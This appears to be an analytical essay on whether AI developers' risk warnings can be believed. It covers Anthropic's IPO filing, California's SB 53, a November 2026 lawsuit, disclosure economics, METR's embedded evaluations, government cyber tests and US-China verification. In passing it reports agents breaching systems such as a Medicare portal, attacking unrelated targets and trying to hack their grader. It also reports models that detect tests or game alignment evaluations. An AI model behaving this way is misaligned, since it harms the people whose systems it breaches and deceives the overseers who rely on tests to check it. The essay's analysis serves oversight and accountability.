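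#### Extreme or understated

Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of stock market listings, and Nolan wrote much the same. Bloomberg called them "unusually exhaustive" in *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter on AI, took nearly the opposite view of the same text. He argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

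The reporters compared Anthropic's prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compared it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Both comparisons are valid. Hardly any other prospectus mentions a threat to humanity. But Hubinger's 10% and his admission that Anthropic had no plan yet appear in the prospectus only as concerns that various people had raised about systems without appropriate safeguards.

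The difference in tone is weak evidence that Amodei was exaggerating, because lawyers would have softened a sincere estimate too. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can break the law if the company doesn't hold that opinion, or if it leaves out important facts about how it reached it. Anyone who put Amodei's 25% in a prospectus would have to be ready to explain where the number came from, which would be hard.

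Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's filing understated how much the company would give up for safety. By his reading, the company told investors that, apart from the embedded evaluators, slowing down would have to be an industry-wide effort. But five weeks later it unilaterally postponed a training run.

His third takeaway is harder on Anthropic. He reports that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. State of AI notes that Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, considers the risk from current models low but worries about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement. Investors therefore learned that the company's plan depends on a capability that worries its own head of alignment research. That is hard to see as advertising for a careful company, and it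 supports Coxon's complaint about racing.

Another complaint, made by Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, is that the filing presents every harm as a possible cost to the company and leaves out harm to anyone else unless it could also affect shareholders. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. State of AI had predicted in September that harms would be presented this way. They are because the filing is meant to tell investors how they could lose money, so its list of risks is a poor guide to how Anthropic ranks the dangers to the public.

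#### Length and the comparison with other companies

The risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or 28%. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors, or at most 15%, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic, 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012.

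Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used almost three-quarters as many words as Anthropic to describe its risks, though people don't generally fear that quantum computers will wipe out humanity. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, said in the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The length of these disclosures mostly reflects how complicated a business is and how nervous its lawyers are, so the page count is almost worthless as evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is.

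#### The warning about politics

Anthropic also told investors that its warnings could hurt the company. It wrote that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company listed possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic did not name Trump, and said it expected to continue its advocacy.

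This is some evidence against Sacks's theory that Anthropic profits from fear, especially as the company could point to real losses, such as its blacklisting by the Pentagon. But the list of risks covers only what could go wrong, so Anthropic had no duty to say there whether the warnings also win customers or favourable rules. The promise to continue the warnings is more informative, because a company that secretly planned to stop issuing them after the listing would have been misleading its new shareholders.

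#### How investors responded

Anthropic's shares weren't trading on 26 October, so the company had no share price that could fall. Mowshowitz mentions a drop of about 4% in prediction markets on the company's value, but he links it to slow third-quarter revenue growth. Three and a half weeks later, investors bought every share on offer and then bid the price up.

Investors may have discounted the warning as a formality, or they may have believed it and decided that the likely profits were worth the risk. The sale doesn't show which, but it suggests that Anthropic gave up little by including the sentence on existential risk, as assumed in the $10 million example. That makes the sentence a weaker signal.

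### California's rule against misleading statements

Securities law protects people who buy shares, but SB 53 has a rule meant to protect everyone else. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) forbids any developer above the law's computing threshold from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. The largest developers also must not misrepresent whether they are following their own published safety plans.

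The rule exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer who was sincerely optimistic but had ignored alarming test results would meet the first condition but probably not the second. An analysis by the California Legislature lists this exemption among the late amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

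Unlike securities law, SB 53 covers exaggeration as well as concealment, so California could in principle fine a company for claiming that its new model was more dangerous than it is. But the clause barely applies to p(doom) estimates. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying over $1 billion in property, in a single incident. That would include extinction, but the statement has to be about the developer's own frontier models, which the law defines as models that have already been trained. Hubinger was talking about models that don't exist yet, and Amodei's 25% was about how AI turns out overall. The clause applies much more clearly to a claim such as "this model can't help anyone make a biological weapon."

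It also binds only developers. Sacks, Trump and the donors behind Leading the Future can say what they like.

California's attorney general enforces the rule, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes. A company would worry far more about an investigation that made its internal documents public than about the fine.

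Readers of that explainer disagreed about whether the clause would silence people. One argued that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophe makes it safest to avoid the subject where discussing it is optional, as in podcasts and blog posts. Another replied that companies already had reasons to avoid it, and that penalizing bad-faith falsehoods is useful where the law also requires detailed reports. Both are probably right, since large developers can avoid the subject in interviews but not in the risk summaries they have to publish.

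#### Protection for employees who report

A rule against false statements is hard to enforce when the evidence is inside the company. SB 53 therefore also protects employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53.

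In the earlier example, if an executive was downplaying the risk, a memo contradicting him had a 30% chance of becoming public. When no memo appeared, the listener's suspicion of him fell only from 50% to 42%. If whistleblower protections raised the chance of disclosure to 60%, the listener's suspicion would fall to 29%. An honest executive therefore gains from whistleblower protections at his own company, because they make his employees' silence stronger evidence that he is honest.

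That benefit goes mostly to the state. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public gets a yearly summary without names, starting in January 2027. The law would have given Coxon little protection, because he worked on pretraining research rather than risk assessment, and a social media post is not a report to any of the listed recipients. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protection.

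### The suit of November 2026

Chakravorti quotes a filing in which Anthropic warned that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". That risk came true 17 days after the filing, on 12 November, when four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco.

The plaintiffs want a court to stop the companies from developing the most advanced models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people challenge unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the practices they call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. No defendant had responded by the next day, and no court had ruled. One obstacle is that private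 plaintiffs under this law must show that the practice cost them money or property.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) treats the defendants' leaders almost as expert witnesses. The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, Amodei's 25% estimate and Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". They also take the passage on insurance from Anthropic's amended filing, which was only two days old. Then they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

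Altman and Musk made those remarks before OpenAI existed, when the words could hardly have hurt them. The legal consequences came more than ten years later, so they don't make the remarks more credible. An executive's warning today is different, because everyone in the industry has seen how plaintiffs can use such warnings.

The plaintiffs also sued Meta, although the strongest statement they quote from Zuckerberg is a mild remark about keeping control of superintelligence "so it serves rather than endangers us". If companies that say little about AI risk are sued alongside companies that say a lot, speaking frankly adds less legal risk than the complaint makes it appear.

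Anthropic's lawyers will probably try to win on grounds that reveal little about what Amodei believes, such as whether the plaintiffs have any right to sue. Arguing about his 25% figure could reveal more, but they have reason to avoid it. If they told a judge that it wasn't a serious estimate, critics would quote them for years, and if they accepted it, they would have to explain why the company should be free to continue.

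### More credible warnings, or fewer

Legal risk should make the remaining warnings more believable if it mostly deters people who warn for profit. In the opening example, believers warned with probability 0.9 and non-believers with probability 0.6. Suppose fear of lawsuits lowers these to 0.7 and 0.2, with believers deterred less because they also care about the danger. A warning then raises a listener's confidence that the speaker is a believer from 50% to 78%, instead of to 60%. But 20 of every 100 believers now stay silent when they would otherwise have spoken, and the public doesn't learn what they knew.

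That assumes a lawsuit is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, which is roughly true of the November suit. But most suits would come after a disaster, so they are more likely if the danger is real. Suppose a company that warned and carried on would owe an extra $5 billion in punitive damages if its model then caused a disaster. If it puts the chance at 10%, warning adds $500 million to its expected costs. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, warning adds $5 million. If a reputation for candour is worth $100 million, the company with the low estimate will warn and the one with the high estimate will keep quiet, so the legal risk would make the warnings misleading.

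A penalty for hiding the danger has the opposite effect. An extra $5 billion penalty for concealment gives the frightened company a $500 million reason to speak and the other company a $5 million reason. If courts punished warning and concealment equally after a disaster, the two effects would cancel out. Credibility therefore depends heavily on the law treating concealment more harshly than candour. The Securities Act does this for investors. SB 53 does it only weakly for the public, because a $1 million fine is too small to offset much of the incentive to stay silent.

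The suit has not visibly deterred the most outspoken people so far. Amodei published his second essay on slowing down 18 days after it. But he is among the people it was least likely to silence, and he had just told shareholders to expect more warnings. The warnings lost would be those of executives who have never said much and employees who decide not to write a post, and their silence would go unnoticed.

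Lawmakers could reduce the loss by adapting an old rule of evidence. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement that a company made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, because companies might otherwise delay the improvement. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a candid warning as proof of fault, while leaving liability for concealment unchanged. But a company could then issue any warning it liked without legal risk, including one meant to sell the product, so a warning would again be weak evidence of what the company believed. Limiting the protection to specific findings, such as test results, would avoid most of this problem, because outsiders can check whether a test result is real.

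## Evidence that rivals and governments can check

A company that can show a real test result doesn't need anyone to trust its motives. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. The receiver or a trusted third party can check the evidence, so its owner can withhold it but can't fake it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that publishing only good results can fail to hide the bad ones, because listeners draw conclusions from silence.

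### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose an outside laboratory has tested the models of three AI companies. The results imply that accidents will cost the safest company $10 million a year on average, the middle one $50 million and the riskiest $75 million. An insurer knows these three figures but not which figure belongs to which company, and it charges each company a premium equal to the accident costs it expects that company to have.

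If nobody publishes, each company pays the average, $45 million. The safest company can cut its premium to $10 million by publishing, so it does. The insurer then knows that the other two companies average $62.5 million and charges each of them that. Now the middle company saves $12.5 million by publishing, so it publishes too. Only the riskiest company remains, and it pays $75 million whether it publishes or not.

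Economists call this unravelling. The insurer learns everything even though each company wants the lowest possible premium. If the companies could only make claims that the insurer couldn't check, all three would say they were the safest and the insurer would learn nothing.

Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that a silent company may simply have nothing to publish. Take six companies, two of each kind, and suppose that only one of each pair has had its models tested. The three untested companies can't prove that they have no results, so the riskiest tested company can stay silent and pass as one of them. The four silent companies have average accident costs of $52.5 million, so the insurer charges each of them that amount, and the company with bad results saves $22.5 million a year. If 90% of companies had results, a silent company's premium would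 be $67.5 million and hiding would save only $7.5 million. A law that required every company to run the test, but not to publish the results, would therefore make bad results harder to hide.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains a real case of Dye's problem. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. It let each participant leave silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information. Musk's xAI isn't in the report, and readers can't tell whether METR never asked it, it declined, or it joined and then left. METR acknowledged that it had not designed this pilot study to provide robust accountability.

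*Discretionary Disclosure* (Robert Verrecchia, 1983) showed that unravelling can also stop because disclosure is expensive. Suppose publishing the results would give away trade secrets worth $30 million. The safest of the three insured companies still publishes, because its $10 million premium plus the $30 million loss is less than the $45 million it would pay if all three stayed silent. For the middle company, publishing would cost a total of $80 million, which is more than the highest premium. It stays silent, and the insurer charges it and the riskiest company $62.5 million each.

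A trusted third-party auditor can restart the process. If the auditor can confirm the middle company's $50 million while giving away only $5 million worth of its secrets, that company pays $55 million in total and has a reason to let the auditor in. The riskiest company is then once again the only one that hasn't disclosed its risk.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in November 2026 Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did this because the details were confidential and might help its competitors speed up. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

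That solves Dye's problem, because readers know the evidence exists, but not Verrecchia's. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence supports rapid acceleration more strongly than the public evidence does. He may be right, but the redactions alone don't show it, because a company would want to protect its methods whichever way the evidence pointed.

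### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its word, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training that produces them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun this work. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes not owning shares in the company they evaluate.

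Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

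These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the whole review, though it did neither. The terms of METR's November assessment, which began in August, were somewhere in between. METR had much deeper access, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

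The access has already exposed one gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a reader would probably have imagined a figure well below two.

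An evaluator can also check a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

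The checks are still small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR worked from records and conversations, and neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

#### Karpf's objection

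Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors, and that banks cooperate because they fear enormous fines. Without that threat, he thinks, the evaluators will end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

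Evaluators are at real risk of capture by the companies they assess, and some of the evidence comes from one evaluator, METR. In its report on the pilot, METR admitted that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

Suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be keeping or breaking its safety commitments. If evaluators would catch a company breaking them 60% of the time, a clean report raises the listener's confidence in the company from 50% to 71%. If friendship or the hope of a job cuts their chance of catching it to 20%, a clean report raises that confidence only to 56%.

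The Enron comparison fits METR less well than it fits some of the others. Enron paid Arthur Andersen tens of millions of dollars a year, whereas METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it did use free tokens. Accenture is a closer match because it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

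Karpf is right that an evaluator without legal power can't make a company stop. But METR has been able to investigate some things without that power, and lawmakers, insurers and investors can act on a published finding. Anthropic can still end the arrangement. If it did, people would notice and many would assume the worst. That prospect is some deterrent, but much less than a bank faces from a regulator that can close it.

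### Tests, incidents and audits

Government testers don't need a company's money or good opinion, although they usually need its permission to test an unreleased model. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and hadn't deliberately planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

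The result confirms that the models have this ability under known conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers intended. The test can't show whether either model would attack a real company without being told to, or whether a criminal could get past the safeguards. Successes are also more informative than failures, since a model may fail only because the testers didn't bring out its full ability.

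The institute, which doesn't sell the models, says the result supports OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' hacking abilities. In April, Altman had called a similar warning from Anthropic fear-based marketing.

An incident report confirms that an event happened. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The most closely studied is the Hugging Face breach, on which METR published its own investigation in August. Amodei describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that anyone who reads the investigation carefully can interpret it about as well as she can, although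 METR kept its prompts and code private.

A breach leaves traces on the victim's computers, which the company responsible doesn't control, so it is hard to invent and risky to conceal. But the company can still report it late. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

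The number of published incidents is a poor way to compare companies. Suppose one company has 25 incidents a year and notices 80% of them, while another has 100 and notices 10%. If both publish everything they notice, the careful company reports 20 incidents and the careless one reports 10.

Outside auditors check compliance with a rule, so an audit's value depends on the rule. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it includes layered controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and that a federal law could follow.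 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and sounding optimistic.

Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. If the standards require only that a company have a safety team, an auditor can confirm that it does without finding out whether the team has ever stopped anything.

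| Source of evidence | What it can verify | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company follows its own safety practices, and whether its public claims match its records | That the evaluators saw what mattered and felt free to publish it |
| Government tests | That a model has an ability in a particular setting | How the model behaves outside the test |
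| Incident reports | That an event happened | How many events nobody noticed or reported |
| Outside audits | That a company meets a written standard | That the standard is strict enough |

### Why this can't verify a 10% chance of extinction

A 10% chance of extinction is mostly a claim about systems that don't exist yet, and it combines several judgements. Someone could reach it by giving an 80% chance that AI far more capable than people arrives within ten years, a 25% chance that it then tries to take control, and a 50% chance that it succeeds and everyone dies. Someone else could accept the first and last figures but put the chance that it tries at 2.5%, and arrive at 1%. Both might have expected GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a simulated network, so seeing it do so may not help decide between their estimates.

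The test result can still change a listener's estimate slightly. Suppose the person who says 10% had given such a result a 90% chance by the end of 2026, and the person who says 1% had given it a 60% chance. A listener who had trusted them equally should now give the first a weight of 60% and the second 40%. This raises the listener's weighted average of the two estimates from 5.5% to 6.4%.

Most of the disagreement in this example is about whether an AI system would try to take control, which is what testers are worst at measuring. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring this. A model may do well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to do well on such tests. She also thinks that companies' current claims about the risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators would do more good by producing new evidence than by checking those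 claims.

### Replacing the probability with a condition

People who disagree about a probability can still agree on what should happen if a test has a certain result. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, described such "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under these commitments, if a model has a certain ability, its developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until they are ready. In his main example, the ability is guiding a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale. The protections must reliably stop even determined users from getting this help and make terrorists very unlikely to obtain the model's weights.

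Suppose the tests cost $5 million, and adding the protections would delay a release at a cost of $500 million. Someone who sees a 1% chance that the next model has the ability expects the rule to cost $10 million. Someone who sees a 60% chance expects it to cost $305 million, but also expects to need the protections. They can agree to the rule without first agreeing on the probability. Because an unworried company expects to pay little, its promise to follow the rule is a poor signal of what it believes, but the low expected cost also makes the promise easier for sceptics to accept.

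Tests for a dangerous ability are hard to design. The ideal experiment would have amateurs try to build a weapon with the model's help, which is too dangerous to allow. Testers therefore use safer and usually easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that does well may lack it too. Testers can also miss an ability that better prompts or tools would bring out, or overestimate a model that has memorised the answers. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by making protections compulsory once tests show that a model is close to having the ability.

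Companies and evaluators can also disagree about whether a model has met the condition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic appears to have passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

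A phrase like that leaves too much room for argument. A better rule would specify the test, who runs it, and what happens when the result is uncertain. Suppose a company had to wait 60 days before using a new model for research once its models were improving at twice the old rate. METR's main benchmark estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the rule applied once the best estimate reached 2, Anthropic would not have to wait. If it applied unless the evaluator was confident that the figure was below 2, Anthropic would have to wait. METR also found that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the rule would also have to specify the method in advance.

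A company can also rewrite what it must do when the condition is met. According to Karnofsky's primer, OpenAI's policy in 2024 barred further development of any model whose risk was still "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this ban with a requirement for sufficient safeguards during development. GPT-6.2 Astra now has a "Critical" rating for hacking and is available to the public. That may comply with the newer rule, but the British test verified only the model's hacking ability, and OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

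### What one government could show another

A government that promises restraint has to convince a rival that can't sue it, audit it or hire its former staff. Most of the costly signals that Patell and Guest discuss would show the United States' intentions. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival, whatever its intentions. Their suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for model behavior, and using hardware to prevent AI from having certain abilities.

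Such a guarantee is useful as evidence only if the rival can check it. A published specification is little evidence if nobody in Beijing can tell whether the model follows it, or whether the Pentagon has another model that doesn't. Ideally, removing the guarantee would take months and be visible from outside, giving the rival time to respond.

The conduct of private companies also matters. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Chinese officials may therefore interpret a redaction by Anthropic as a decision by Washington.

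Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, set out what outsiders would need to know in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the US election of November 2024. By "benign" he means not significantly dangerous to third parties. Outsiders would need to be confident that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves take its technology, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning to harm anyone. They would also need to be confident that if its plans changed, they would see signs of it early enough to act.

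These requirements are very demanding, and Brundage says no testing so far has come close to meeting them. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same model can help a hospital or an army, and much of the evidence that would reassure a rival is secret for good reasons. But he points out that governments have managed similar checks on worse weapons. Inspectors visit chemical factories without taking their trade secrets. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to test whether their instruments were good enough to police a treaty. Under the later New START treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design.

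Inspectors can also count some parts of AI, mainly chips and data centres. Models are harder to check, because a country can copy one in minutes and show inspectors a harmless version. Brundage mentions the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

Brundage proposes paying informants. Anyone in the world who exposed a false claim of harmlessness, for example by revealing a hidden data centre full of black-market chips, would get a large reward, much as the SEC pays people who report securities fraud. If the scheme worked, it would rarely have to pay, because people who expected to be caught would seldom cheat. But it could also encourage people to invent violations or steal secrets, and anyone who informed on the Chinese or American military would be in serious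 danger. I think the scheme is more promising for checking companies than militaries.

#### The hotline

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. The hotline resembles the confidential channel in Ding's model, except that a rival receives the reports.

A hotline message alone doesn't verify what it claims. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, the US government would probably say it was an accident whether or not that was true. Suppose there is a 90% chance it would say so after an accident and a 70% chance after a deliberate attack. A Chinese official who had thought the two equally likely should then raise their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to only 56%.

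The message would be much more credible if it arrived quickly, because a government that had launched an attack would be unlikely to warn its target before the target noticed. Suppose a government would send such a warning with probability 0.05 after an attack and 0.5 after an accident. An early warning should then raise the official's estimate that the incident was an accident from 50% to 91%. The official could also check the details against China's own computer logs. But an early warning requires the company to tell its own government at once, and a delay like the three months in the Medicare case would make it impossible.

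The Cold War hotline worked best when each side could check a message against what it saw. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Washington used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving American carriers were going to the ship's aid. Soviet ships were watching the carriers, so Moscow could check whether the planes went anywhere else.

#### Openness and secrecy

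Evidence that reassures a rival can also help it catch up. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, partly because AI companies learn safety methods from one another mainly through what they make public. But Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because competitors might use it to speed up their own development. A government would have a similar worry about a foreign army, since records proving that a data centre had trained nothing for six weeks might also reveal how many chips it had and how to attack it.

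Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without revealing the evidence, and that rivals could exchange information in small steps, each depending on the last. He also accepts that some governments won't want to look harmless, because they think being feared deters attacks.

It isn't obvious who would count as neutral. METR is an American nonprofit, and a Chinese official who sees Google DeepMind as an arm of the American state has little reason to accept METR's word about evidence that Anthropic has blacked out. For now, that official can rely more on what China can observe itself, such as the size of American data centres in satellite photographs. Those photographs show how much computing power the United States has, but not what models it is training or how it intends to use them.
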